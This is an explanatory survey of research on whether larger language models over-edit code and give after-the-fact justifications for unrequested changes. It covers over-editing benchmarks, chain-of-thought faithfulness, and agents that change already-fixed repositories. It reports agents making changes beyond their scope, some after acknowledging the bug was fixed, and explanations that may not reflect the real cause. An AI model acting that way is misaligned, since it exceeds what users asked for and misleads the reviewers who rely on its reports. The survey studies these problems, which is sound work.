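# Whether larger language models rationalize unrequested changes more than smaller ones

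## What the question asks and what "larger" means

Programmers use large language models, which learn to predict text from large amounts of it, to write and repair code. When repairing code, the models often change more than they need to. In an example from *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), by Zhu, Lim and Kan, a Python function has an off-by-one error, meaning a boundary is wrong by one step, and changing one line fixes it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code checks the inputs, converts data types, masks missing values and resamples a curve. It passes the same five tests as the one-line fix, so the extra changes weren't needed to pass them.

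Suppose the programmer asks why the model added the 60 lines. The model might answer that real data has gaps, that the old function would have crashed on them, and that a robust fix should handle them now. All of that could be true and still have nothing to do with why the model added them. The question is whether larger models more often make changes nobody requested and then justify them with good reasons that didn't lead to the changes.

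An *unrequested change* is any edit or action that was neither requested nor needed for the task, whether or not it does harm. In code repair, it is usually *over-editing*, which means fixing the bug but changing more code than the smallest correct fix requires. While working on a harmless task, an agent (a model that runs commands and edits files over many steps) can also take an *overeager action*, which is a step outside the scope the user authorized. A *justification* is the reason a model gives for a change, true or not. It is a *rationalization* if that reason did not produce the change and serves to make the change look warranted. The *review gate* is the point where a person or program accepts or rejects a proposed change.

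Sometimes the wider fix is right, and its justification may be sound. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took thousands of working patches by coding agents, reverted each block of changed code in turn, and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded. By that standard, a third of the code blocks in human developers' patches were unneeded too. Further checks on behavior the tests did not cover showed that about 35% of the agents' apparently unneeded blocks did what the developer's patch also did. Zhu and colleagues had an annotator review 100 unusually large repairs that worked, and the annotator judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes.

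An honest mistake is a separate case. A model may treat an off-by-one error as a sign that the whole function handles its inputs carelessly, add checks for that reason, and say so. The diagnosis is wrong, but the model has given its real reason for the change. Zhu and colleagues suspect that much over-editing starts this way, because a one-token bug can look like evidence of a missing safeguard.

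Checking whether a justification is true does not settle whether it is a rationalization, because a model can give a true reason that played no part in its decision, or make an honest mistake and give the false reason it acted on. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) describes the typical case, in which the model guesses an answer in its internal reasoning, then presents an explanation that looks like a careful derivation. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) creates a pure case by training a model on prompts that reveal the correct answer and ask for plausible reasoning towards it. A model can rationalize without intending to mislead anyone or to achieve an objective. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, reserves the word "deceit" for output that misrepresents what the system knows and is produced with both intentions.

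### Four questions that researchers can measure

The first question is whether the model makes an unrequested change at all. Researchers can compare its edit with a known smallest fix, or remove parts of the edit and see what stops working.

The next question is whether the model defends the change when asked about it, meaning that it justifies and keeps the change instead of withdrawing it. This may depend a good deal on whether the model treats the change as its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model that could see its own earlier answer tended to stick to it. This tendency nearly disappeared when the experimenters told the model that the answer came from a different model.

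It is much harder to establish whether the stated reason is the one that actually drove the model's choice. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it, so the written reasoning can shape the answer. But it may not, because the model may already strongly favor one answer when the reasoning begins. Researchers can test this by altering the reasoning, for instance by inserting an error, and checking whether the answer changes. This measures *reliance*. They can also plant something that demonstrably sways the answer, such as a hint, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. This measures *disclosure*. Researchers use *faithfulness* for both, although a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

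A further problem is that the reason a model gives afterwards may not be one it had at the time. Shkolnikov shows this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and to reply only "DONE", then asks for the number some turns later. If the experimenter switches off all randomness until that last reply, every run reaches the final question in an identical state, so no run can have been holding a number of its own. Yet the answers can still differ between runs once randomness is back on for the reply. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the error of taking such a later report as proof of an earlier choice or reason. Explanations of finished edits are open to the same error, because the model writes them with the edit already in view. Such an explanation may be accurate, but its existence is no evidence that it is. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old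 Write?* (2026) reaches a similar view of the explanations models gave for their guesses about an author's age after learning the truth. It concludes that such explanations are plausible text but poor evidence about the process behind the judgment.

At least when a model's stated reason names something missing, we can test the reason without looking inside the model by adding what was missing and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models choose among candidates with short profiles and say what was wrong with a rival. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rejected one film, saying its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence mentioning the death and asked again, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change the choice, so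 in this instance the stated reason had some effect on it.

The results were less clear across the whole experiment. Supplying the missing fact affected choices more than adding the irrelevant sentence in one group of three models (odds ratio 3.57), but a second group of three showed no clear effect. About 32% of the specific complaints were about a gap that the profile did not have. The irrelevant sentence also changed choices more when it was added to the profile of the rival the model had named than to one the model had not mentioned. A study without the irrelevant sentence as a control could therefore easily mistake the effect of adding any text for evidence that the model's stated reason influenced its choice.

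The method would also apply to code. Suppose a model adds a check, and the explanation it generates is that inputs may be missing. The experimenter can first state that inputs are never missing, then request the same repair and see whether the model still adds the check. A run with an irrelevant statement instead would serve as the control.

The last question is whether the change passes review. The justification has no effect on a test suite's result, but it may strongly influence a person or another model acting as reviewer. Tests and reviewers also disagree about ordinary working code. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

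No published study seems to have measured, across model sizes, how often models defend changes nobody asked for. The closest is an audit by Goel and colleagues, who showed models 6,345 finished patches, most of them written by the same model, and told them to justify every block of changes and drop any they could not justify. About two thirds of the blocks the models dropped were unneeded, but they removed only 35.5% of all the unneeded code. The audit did not test whether the stated reasons had produced the code, so it does not show that the models rationalized what they kept. Its figures also pool 17 models with no breakdown by size, so an answer about size has to come from separate evidence on each part of the question.

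### Why the parts may move in different directions

A larger model might edit less because it locates a bug more precisely, or edit more because it notices more things to improve. Either way, its justifications would probably read well, which helps a change pass review whether or not the stated reason is the real one.

Evidence on whether larger models' stated reasons better match their behavior is mixed. Lanham and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks tested. This is an instance of *inverse scaling*, where a property gets worse as models get larger. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found improvement with size on a different test. Ten models classified a text, edited it as little as possible to try to change their own classification, and then classified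 the edited version. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in how often the classification changed. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models better identify what their decisions depend on. Some of the gain may come from ordinary writing skill, since a stronger model is also better at turning a favorable film review into an unfavorable one.

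Other relevant properties also change with model size. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports that writing out reasoning made almost no difference to average scores at 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters (a drop of 0.05 points), but raised them by 1.2 points at 7 billion and 1.84 at 32 billion. A small model may therefore rely on its reasoning without benefiting from it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models near 70 billion parameters were clearly less uncertain about the next token when processing their own text than when processing other models' text, while models near 2 billion showed essentially no difference. This doesn't establish whether large models judge their own edits more leniently, but it is a reason not to assume that self-review works the same way at every size.

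Because the parts multiply, a trend in one can hide a trend in another. In a hypothetical example, a small model makes unrequested changes in 40 of 100 repairs and reviewers accept a quarter of them, so ten get in. A larger model makes only 20 such changes but explains them well enough that reviewers accept half, so ten get in again. The larger model would look better if a study counted only the changes, and worse if it measured only the acceptance rate.

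### What counts as a larger model

Strictly speaking, a model's size is its number of parameters, the values set during training. Developers of open models publish these counts, often for a whole family of models with a similar design. Zhu and colleagues compared sizes within one such family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which runs from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Kalyvas and colleagues also compared sizes only within a family, because models from different families differ in architecture and training data as well as size.

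For closed commercial models, the parameter count is usually secret, and "larger" tends to mean the full product rather than the "mini" version. Price and position in the catalogue suggest which model is bigger, but the tiers may also differ in training. Results may also not rise or fall steadily with tier. Goel and colleagues report the average share of a patch's code blocks that were needed to pass the tests for three Anthropic models of the same series: 91% for Haiku 5.5, the smallest tier, 93% for Sonnet 5.5, and 90% for Opus 5.5, the largest, with overlapping margins of error.

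People also say "larger" when they mean newer, and this can reverse a finding. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents ten times in a row to tidy small programs that were already clean, and counted the lines each agent changed before it first left the code unchanged. GPT-5.4-mini changed 20.5 times as many lines as the original program contained, the full GPT-5.4 changed 31 times as many, and the newer GPT-5.5 changed 9.5 times as many. The problem seems to grow with size if we compare mini with the full GPT-5.4, but to shrink if we compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. Neither comparison isolates size, because a new generation also brings new data and training methods.

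More reasoning at run time doesn't make a model larger, because the parameters stay the same. It is sometimes grouped with size because it also makes a model more capable and more expensive to use. Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on one binary-search program at five effort settings, from none to the highest, with ten runs at each. The model made substantial edits throughout the range, and at higher effort it more often removed code it had added earlier or restored code it had deleted. These results are useful for choosing an effort setting, but they are not evidence about model size.

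This leaves parameter count within one open family as the only comparison that comes close to isolating size, and it has two weaknesses. Studies of over-editing generally score only repairs that work, and small models produce fewer of them. Zhu and colleagues warn that their smallest models' scores are averages over a few successes. Those successes may well also be on the easier bugs, so a small model can look restrained because it failed on the bugs where a larger one over-edited.

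The other weakness is that developers often build small models by *distillation*, which means training them on the output of larger ones. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba made its Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters this way, along with a 30-billion-parameter model of a different design. Each small model first learned from responses written by larger "teacher" models. It then wrote its own responses and was trained to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same approach for the lightweight models in a later series that also handles images.

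A student model trained this way may pick up its teacher's habits of editing and explaining along with its skills. If every size of Qwen3 over-edited equally, it could be because size makes no difference or because the small models had copied the large ones. A jump in over-editing between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models would be just as hard to interpret, because the 14-billion model is a student and the 32-billion model is a teacher.

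## Code repairs that change more than the bug requires

Researchers need a baseline to tell how much of a repair was unnecessary, and an early study used test coverage. In *Can It Edit?*, Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models 105 hand-written Python editing tasks. For edits that passed the tests, they measured *ExcessCode*, the share of changed lines that never ran during those tests. They concluded that larger models left less excess code, but their figures only partly support this. With brief instructions, the score of the DeepSeek-Coder base models fell from 2.79 at 1.3 billion parameters to 1.25 at 6.7 billion and 0.62 at 33 billion, though the first figure had a standard error of 2.29. The score of the instruction-tuned versions fell from 0.32 to 0.22 and then rose to 0.51.

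Coverage also misses a lot of over-editing because, as Goel and colleagues point out, a line can run without being needed. Many of the 60 lines that GPT-5.4 added to fix an off-by-one error would probably run on every call, so coverage would count them as useful.

### Measuring an edit against the smallest fix

Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by adding bugs to working code. They took 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests, and put one or two small bugs into each solution, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", making a loop run one step too far, or reversing a sort. They kept a function only if the bugs made its tests fail. Undoing the bugs gives a known fix. Half of these fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines. The functions average about ten lines.

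Call the broken function C, the original G (for "gold") and the model's version M. After removing comments and formatting, Zhu and colleagues count the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one version into another, and divide by the length of the longer version. This gives a distance d between 0 and 1. The *excess edit distance* is

E = d(M,C) − d(G,C)

Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens and the right fix replaces one of them. Then d(G,C) is 1/100, or 0.01. If a model returns a working function of 130 tokens that is 40 token edits from the broken one, d(M,C) is 40/130, or about 0.308. The excess is the difference, 0.298. A model that made only the one-token fix would score zero.

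Because of the division, the score rises more slowly as a model adds more code. Adding 100 tokens to a 100-token function gives a score of 0.5, and adding 300 gives only 0.75. An average excess therefore understates the size of the largest rewrites.

A short edit can still make code harder to follow, for instance by nesting one condition inside another, so Zhu and colleagues also report *added cognitive complexity*. Cognitive complexity is a standard score that rises with branches, loops and nesting. The added complexity is the score of the model's version minus that of the original.

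Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, without seeing the scores or model names, to test whether these numbers match what programmers care about. For each pair, they picked the patch that was easier to review and the one that better preserved the original code. When a majority had a preference, they found the patch with the lower excess edit distance easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Excess edit distance predicted their choices better than added cognitive complexity, which agreed with them in only 72.7% and 69.2% of cases.

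### Size within one family

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on the Qwen2.5-Coder models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, ending each request with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The share of functions whose repair passed all the tests generally rose with size. The excess edit distance of the working repairs did not fall steadily, rising from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

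That increase is small, roughly two extra tokens per repair, because the functions average about 110 tokens. It counts against the idea that scale fixes over-editing, but on its own it is weak evidence that scale makes over-editing worse.

Another set of runs, which used prompts without tests and included a much larger model, had results in the same direction. The last column gives the results when the request also included an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible.

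| Model | Pass rate, plain request | Excess, plain request | Excess, asked to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 80.3% | 0.135 | 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 78.2% | 0.155 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 81.2% | 0.159 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 77.2% | 0.220 | 0.138 |

In both families, the larger model edited more and fixed slightly fewer functions. The gap in editing is wider between the two Qwen3-Coder models, which differ in size by a factor of 16, though they use only about 3 and 35 billion parameters for any one token. The gap is much smaller when the request asks the model to preserve the existing code, and in the older family it almost disappears. Any effect of size therefore seems to be largely a default that one sentence in the request can change. Still, these are only two pairs of models from one developer.

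The smallest models' averages rest on few repairs because Zhu and colleagues reasonably left out the failures. Counting them could make the least capable model look like the most careful one. A model that returns the broken function untouched has a distance of zero from it, so in the example above its excess would be −0.01, better than a perfect repair. Comparing two models only on functions that both fixed would be fairer. Zhu and colleagues did this when they compared models with and without reasoning, but their size comparison averages over each model's own successes.

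Results can be very different when failed edits are included. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models apply real changes to functions in the Rust programming language, and measured every edit whether or not it worked. They scored each edit from 0, the smallest any of the five made on that task, to 1, the largest. On code written by Qwen3.5, the open model Olmo3 7B made much larger edits than Olmo3.1 32B, with average scores of 0.64 and 0.32.

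Most of those edits failed, however. The 7-billion-parameter model passed all the tests on 17% of these tasks, and the 32-billion one on 40%. In one failure, the small model needed only to add a case to a function, but it also added a type definition that would not compile. The small model's edits to Qwen3.5's code averaged 413 characters. They averaged 93 on the tasks where both it and a retrained version of it succeeded, although those tasks were probably easier too. Measuring only the successful edits would have missed much of the rewriting.

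### Differences between frontier models

Commercial models differ from one another far more than the Qwen sizes do. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting fixed 82.3% of the functions with an average excess of 0.299, about the same as in the worked example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, without reasoning, fixed 91.8% with an average excess of 0.070, so a working fix does not require large edits.

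Neither model's parameter count is public, so outsiders can't tell whether size plays a part in this contrast. Within one Anthropic generation, the larger tier edited less (0.079 for Opus 4.6 and 0.101 for Sonnet 4.6), which is the reverse of the Qwen result.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) confirms the contrast with different bugs and a different measure. It also plants bugs in working code, but it reports *precision*, roughly the share of a model's edited lines that the fix needed. On bugs spanning several lines, some in files from real software projects, precision was 60.9% for GPT-5.5 and 77.8% for Opus 4.7, even though the prompt asked for minimal edits. GPT-5.5 still passed the tests more often (84.3% against 75.8%), so choosing between the two by test results alone would favor the model that over-edits more.

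Letting a model reason before it answers has mixed effects. Zhu and colleagues compared functions that a model fixed both with and without reasoning. Reasoning slightly reduced unnecessary changes for most of the models they compared, but slightly increased them for Opus 4.7. It also made the code that GPT-5.5 added noticeably more complex. When the prompt included an instruction to preserve the original code, reasoning led Grok 4.3 and Sonnet 4.6 to edit less, but DeepSeek V3.2 to edit more.

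Work on whole repositories is harder to score, because a large patch may contain changes a team wants. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, Goel and colleagues found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. But 61% of the edits that weren't needed for the fix were tests, which reviewers may welcome. The share of a model's code that was needed had no clear relation to how many tasks the model solved (a correlation of −0.10 across 18 models).

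On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five languages, the models that solved more tasks left more unneeded code, with a correlation of −0.59. This result is about ability rather than size, but larger models usually solve more tasks. It suggests that more capable models don't make smaller edits, and that on long tasks they may make larger ones. However, DeepSWE's tests are a loose standard, because about a fifth of the code in an average developer's patch is also unneeded by that standard.

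The average can also overstate the size of a typical repair. *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark of web programming, reports that the median repair changed 16 to 19 lines, depending on the model. This was close to the human fixes, but occasional repairs were much larger.

### What the extra edits do

The largest rewrites suggest what a model would have to justify if asked. Zhu and colleagues collected 530 working repairs by five frontier models, each with an excess of at least 0.5, and had GPT-5.5 label what each repair added, allowing more than one label. About 64% added broad input checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again in a different way instead of patching the existing code. About 35% changed what the function returned or did, and 24% added features such as extra plotting.

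In one task, GPT-5.5 needed to correct a condition, the timing of a loop and a line index in a function that logs processor use. It also changed the output file from one record per line to a single array. The tests passed, but a program that read the file line by line would presumably have broken. In another task, DeepSeek V3.2 needed only to correct a sample count and an index. It drew a new figure with extra points, an analytic curve, lines for the mean, a legend and a grid.

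GPT-5.5, one of the five models under study, assigned the labels. When five models independently labeled 500 repairs, they agreed well on most categories but only moderately on whether a repair had changed the function's output or effects. Excluding GPT-5.5's own repairs lowered the share with defensive checks from 64% to 53%.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* found a different mix from Zhu and colleagues among repairs that passed the tests but contained avoidable edits. Redundant checks made up only 9.8%, while 66.8% altered code that had been correct. Much of the difference is probably because Zhu and colleagues looked only at the most extreme rewrites, and the benchmark's models were instructed to edit as little as possible. About 2% of the seemingly excessive patches in the benchmark fixed real bugs that the reference solution had missed.

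Models over-edit even when they can fix the bug. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, excess editing was greatest for wrong slice bounds, where code takes one item too many or too few from a list. The average excess for these bugs was 0.353, yet models fixed them 87.4% of the time, more often than the other high-excess bug types.

Added checks, the most common kind of extra edit, may also be among the easiest to defend, since inputs can always be malformed. It is harder to justify changing a file format nobody mentioned. But Zhu and colleagues labeled the edits without asking the models to explain them, so the labels don't show whether the models added checks to make the code more robust.

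### Asking for a smaller edit

The simplest remedy is to ask for a smaller edit. Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the end of their request. The average excess across 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with a decrease in every setting, and added cognitive complexity dropped by 26.6% on average. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the smaller edits didn't lead to more failed repairs.

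The instruction reduced editing most in the models that edited most without it. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Opus 4.7 fell from 0.070 to 0.056. Even with the instruction, GPT-5.5 edited more than twice as much as Opus 4.7 did without it.

The wording of the request also matters. With Qwen3-14B, the excess was 0.123 for a plain request, 0.074 with the standard preservation clause, 0.035 when the request asked for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 when it set a limit of three lines. Pass rates were similar across all four. Within this one model, changing the wording made a bigger difference than going from 14 to 32 billion parameters did in the Qwen2.5-Coder family.

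Small models may respond less well to requests for minimal changes. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted a repair as precise only if it passed the tests and changed no more lines than the reference fix. On Python bugs, asking for minimal changes raised GPT-4's share of precise repairs from 52.2% to 62.6%, and that of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B from 60.7% to 66.5%. The 3B version's share fell slightly, from 33.7% to 32.1%. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that their clause reduced excess changes at every size in the same family. Both results can hold, because a model that cuts a huge rewrite to a moderate one lowers its average excess without producing a precise repair.

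In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, Olmo3 7B got a much longer instruction listing what to leave alone, including variable names and the style of error handling. Its edits became slightly smaller on code written by three of the five models and larger on code written by the other two. Goel and colleagues cite work on whole repositories in which asking for minimal patches barely helped. Most of the good results for prompting come from short functions and fairly capable models.

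A model that edits precisely when told to may not do so by default. When *Precise Debugging Benchmark* removed its instruction to edit minimally, the precision of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models under the usual prompt, dropped by 40 percentage points.

### Training models to edit less

Training has a larger and more lasting effect. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 programs that they had broken in known ways. They then tested it on the same kinds of bug and on 20 new kinds, to see whether it had learned a general habit or only memorized particular corrections.

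They compared several training methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce the smallest fix for each program. In a variant, the model writes eight repairs of its own and learns from the working ones with the smallest edits, up to three of them. *Direct preference optimization* uses the same eight repairs to train the model to favor the smallest working repair over the largest working one.

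In *reinforcement learning*, the model wrote 16 repairs, each received a score, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a working one scored 0.1 minus its excess edit distance. The working repair in the earlier example, with an excess of 0.298, would score −0.198, barely better than a failed one. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 would score worse than a failed one.

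The table shows the results. LiveCodeBench is a general programming test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, smallest fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, own best repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference optimization | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
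| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training on the smallest fixes worked almost perfectly on familiar bugs but failed on more than half of the new ones. Its tiny excess on new bugs is misleading because it counts only the repairs that worked, as with the smallest untrained models. The training also badly damaged the model's general programming ability. Reinforcement learning preserved that ability, and its excess on new bugs was about half that of preference optimization. The larger number of attempts doesn't explain this advantage, since reinforcement learning reached an excess of 0.030 and a pass rate of 76.3% with only eight attempts per program.

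Supervised training can work better if the training data marks which code to keep. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared each buggy program with its fix and marked the tokens that should stay the same. Against ordinary supervised fine-tuning, this method reduced the average edit size by up to 32.6% and raised the pass rate by up to 65.6% in relative terms.

The reward can cause over-editing even when model size stays the same. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded the 4-billion-parameter model only for passing the tests, its excess on new bugs was 0.189, compared with 0.050 with the full reward, and its pass rate was lower, at 73.5%. The difference in excess, 0.139, is about seven times the gap between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder models, although the two experiments used different programs.

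Ke and colleagues saw the same problem develop. As they trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with rewards only for correctness, the models fixed more programs but rewrote more of each one. The effect was strongest in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, while its share of precise repairs fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. The model reached the same pass rate with a reward that penalized larger edits once it could usually fix a program, and almost all its working repairs were then precise.

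This suggests that over-editing could increase with model size even if size doesn't cause it. If a developer trains its largest models hardest on passing tests, those models could make the largest edits. This is a guess for commercial models, because their developers seldom publish these training details.

Zhu and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen3 base models from 4 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, the excess fell steadily during training while the pass rate held or improved. They then tested the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, although the training had used only artificial Python bugs. The smaller model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 and the larger model's from 0.105 to 0.074, so the two hardly differed before training but the smaller one had less excess afterwards. These results come from few repairs,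 because the models fixed only about 7% and 15% of the bugs.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With enough added weights, the excess was 0.051, almost the same as after full training. This suggests that editing lightly takes little new skill, and they conclude that it is mostly a matter of style. If that is right, there is no strong reason to expect a model to edit more lightly just because it is larger.

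### Editing code that another model wrote

How much a model changes also depends on whether it wrote the code itself. Zhong and colleagues had each of their five models write its own working version of functions from real Rust projects. All five models then tried to make the same change, taken from the project's history, to each version. The four open models changed less of their own code than of another model's in 14 of 16 pairings, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Qwen3.5, for instance, averaged 0.24 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 on the others'.

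Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model in the study, was an exception, with little difference between how it edited its own code and how it edited other models' code. The models also succeeded in writing different sets of functions, so some of the gap may come from the tasks rather than from who wrote the code. Scoring each edit against the other models' edits on the same task should reduce this problem.

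Zhong and colleagues suggest that models have different style preferences and rewrite unfamiliar code to match their own. In one case, Olmo3 7B renamed a variable in Qwen3.5's code from "tmp_dir" to "td", though the task did not call for it. If so, a benchmark built from other people's code may overstate how much a model would change its own code.

They then trained Olmo3 7B to make smaller edits, using code that Qwen3.5 had written. Their reward multiplied a score for compiling and passing tests by a score for keeping the edit close in size to the human developer's. After training, Olmo3 7B's edits shrank by roughly half or more on code from all five models. It also passed all the tests more often on code from every model except itself.

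After the training, the model returned the function unchanged in about 20% of tasks, although every task required a change. When a task involved renaming something, the model often failed to carry the new name through the function, an edit that the untrained model sometimes got right. A reward for small edits can therefore teach a model to leave out work that the user asked for.

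## Agents that act when nothing, or less, was asked

The tasks in the previous section all needed some change to the code, but agents that maintain software also receive reports of bugs that someone has already fixed. The right response to these is *abstention*, meaning leaving the code unchanged. Such reports are common. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) cites a study in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of all bug reports.

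FixedBench is a benchmark built from 200 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the repository already contained the developers' own fix when the agent received the original bug report, so the correct patch was empty. Agents could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty, but any other change to the code counted as a failure. The main setup made the fix easy to discover, because it was the latest commit and the tests were ready to run.

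Given only the bug report, agents changed the code anyway in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Most runs used the model developer's own *agent framework*, the program that gives a model its tools, instructions and permissions. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, left the code unchanged in 65.0% of tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, running in Codex CLI, did so in 60.5%.

GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model that is not a mini version, was also among the best three, none of which abstained in more than 67% of tasks. It abstained in 57.6% when run in Sorcar, an open-source framework. The margins of error, about seven percentage points, are too wide to show whether the mini model or GPT-5.3 Codex abstained more often. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the open model Qwen3.5-122B did worse than all three. The one model sold as small was about as restrained as the best of the others,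 though the models also differ in developer, generation and framework.

### How the request changes the result

Gloaguen and colleagues tried four prompts on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
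| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and make no changes if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The last two prompts differ by little more than one sentence, which tells the agent to report that the bug is gone and change nothing. That sentence raised GPT-5.4 mini's abstention rate by 41 points. Without that sentence, asking the agent to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse.

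GPT-5.4 mini's rate of needless edits varied by 52 points across the prompts, and Sonnet 4.6's by 24. GPT-5.4 mini made needless edits more often when the prompt told it to edit, and less often when the prompt said it could stop. Either model could have the higher rate, depending on the wording. The prompt that said the model could stop didn't reduce the number of real bugs either model fixed on the ordinary version of the benchmark.

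Evidence that the bug was already fixed increased abstention less than permission to stop did. When the repository already contained a test for the fixed bug, abstention rates with the plain bug report rose to 72.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Without the history and the ready-made test environment, the rates fell to 50.0% and 52.5%, respectively.

More reasoning had little effect on how often GPT-5.4 mini abstained. It abstained in 61.5% of tasks at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra-high, and the increase was not statistically significant. In the main experiment, the same model abstained in 60.5% of tasks at extra-high effort, so the figure seems to vary more between runs than between effort settings.

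Gloaguen and colleagues call the tendency to edit when nothing needs editing *action bias*. They suspect it comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. That would fit the larger edits Zhu and colleagues saw when they rewarded a model only for passing tests. But Gloaguen and colleagues did not train any models, so their explanation is untested.

Their experiment with half-fixed bugs also complicates it. They took 150 tasks and applied a wrong or incomplete patch written by GPT-5 nano, a very small OpenAI model. The code still needed work, but when given the plain bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left it unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. The prompt that had worked best on fixed bugs raised these rates to 81.3% and 93.6%.

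Sonnet 4.6 edited 35.0% of the repositories that were already correct but only 29.3% of those that were still broken. GPT-5.4 mini edited 39.5% and 22.7%, respectively. A general tendency to edit can't explain this on its own, because it would have led to edits to the broken code too. The agents also seem bad at telling a correct fix from an incorrect one. However, the half-fixed bugs were harder than average. Sonnet 4.6 solved only 27.3% of these tasks even when it started from the original code, without the bad patch.

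### Agents that noticed the fix and edited anyway

An agent might make a needless edit because it mistakenly believes the bug is still there. To estimate how often this happened, Gloaguen and colleagues read 50 of Sonnet 4.6's runs, defined ten kinds of behavior, and had GPT-5.4 label the full set. GPT-5.4 was given the commands and their output but not the model's written thinking, which had led to labeling errors in an earlier check. Measured against human labels, its precision was 80.5% and its recall 75.0%, so the counts below are approximate.

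With the plain bug report, Sonnet 4.6 made needless edits in 70 of the 200 runs. In 18 of those 70 (25.7%), the agent had explicitly acknowledged that the bug was already fixed. These 18 runs are the evidence most relevant to rationalization, because the agent could not truthfully say afterwards that it had edited the code to fix the reported bug.

In 87.1% of the 70 runs, the agent instead fixed a similar problem that the bug report had not described, and in 47.1% it made an edit that did not change the code's behavior. A run could have both labels. Only nine runs lacked the first label, so at least nine of the 18 agents that had acknowledged the fix must have gone on to fix a different problem. Another label, "defense in depth", covered extra fallbacks against the reported bug, which resemble the added checks that Zhu and colleagues found in most of the largest rewrites.

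These labels describe what the agents did, and Gloaguen and colleagues did not ask the agents to explain their actions. An agent that repaired a similar problem might well have given that as its reason. If that was its real reason, the justification would not be a rationalization, even though the edit was unrequested.

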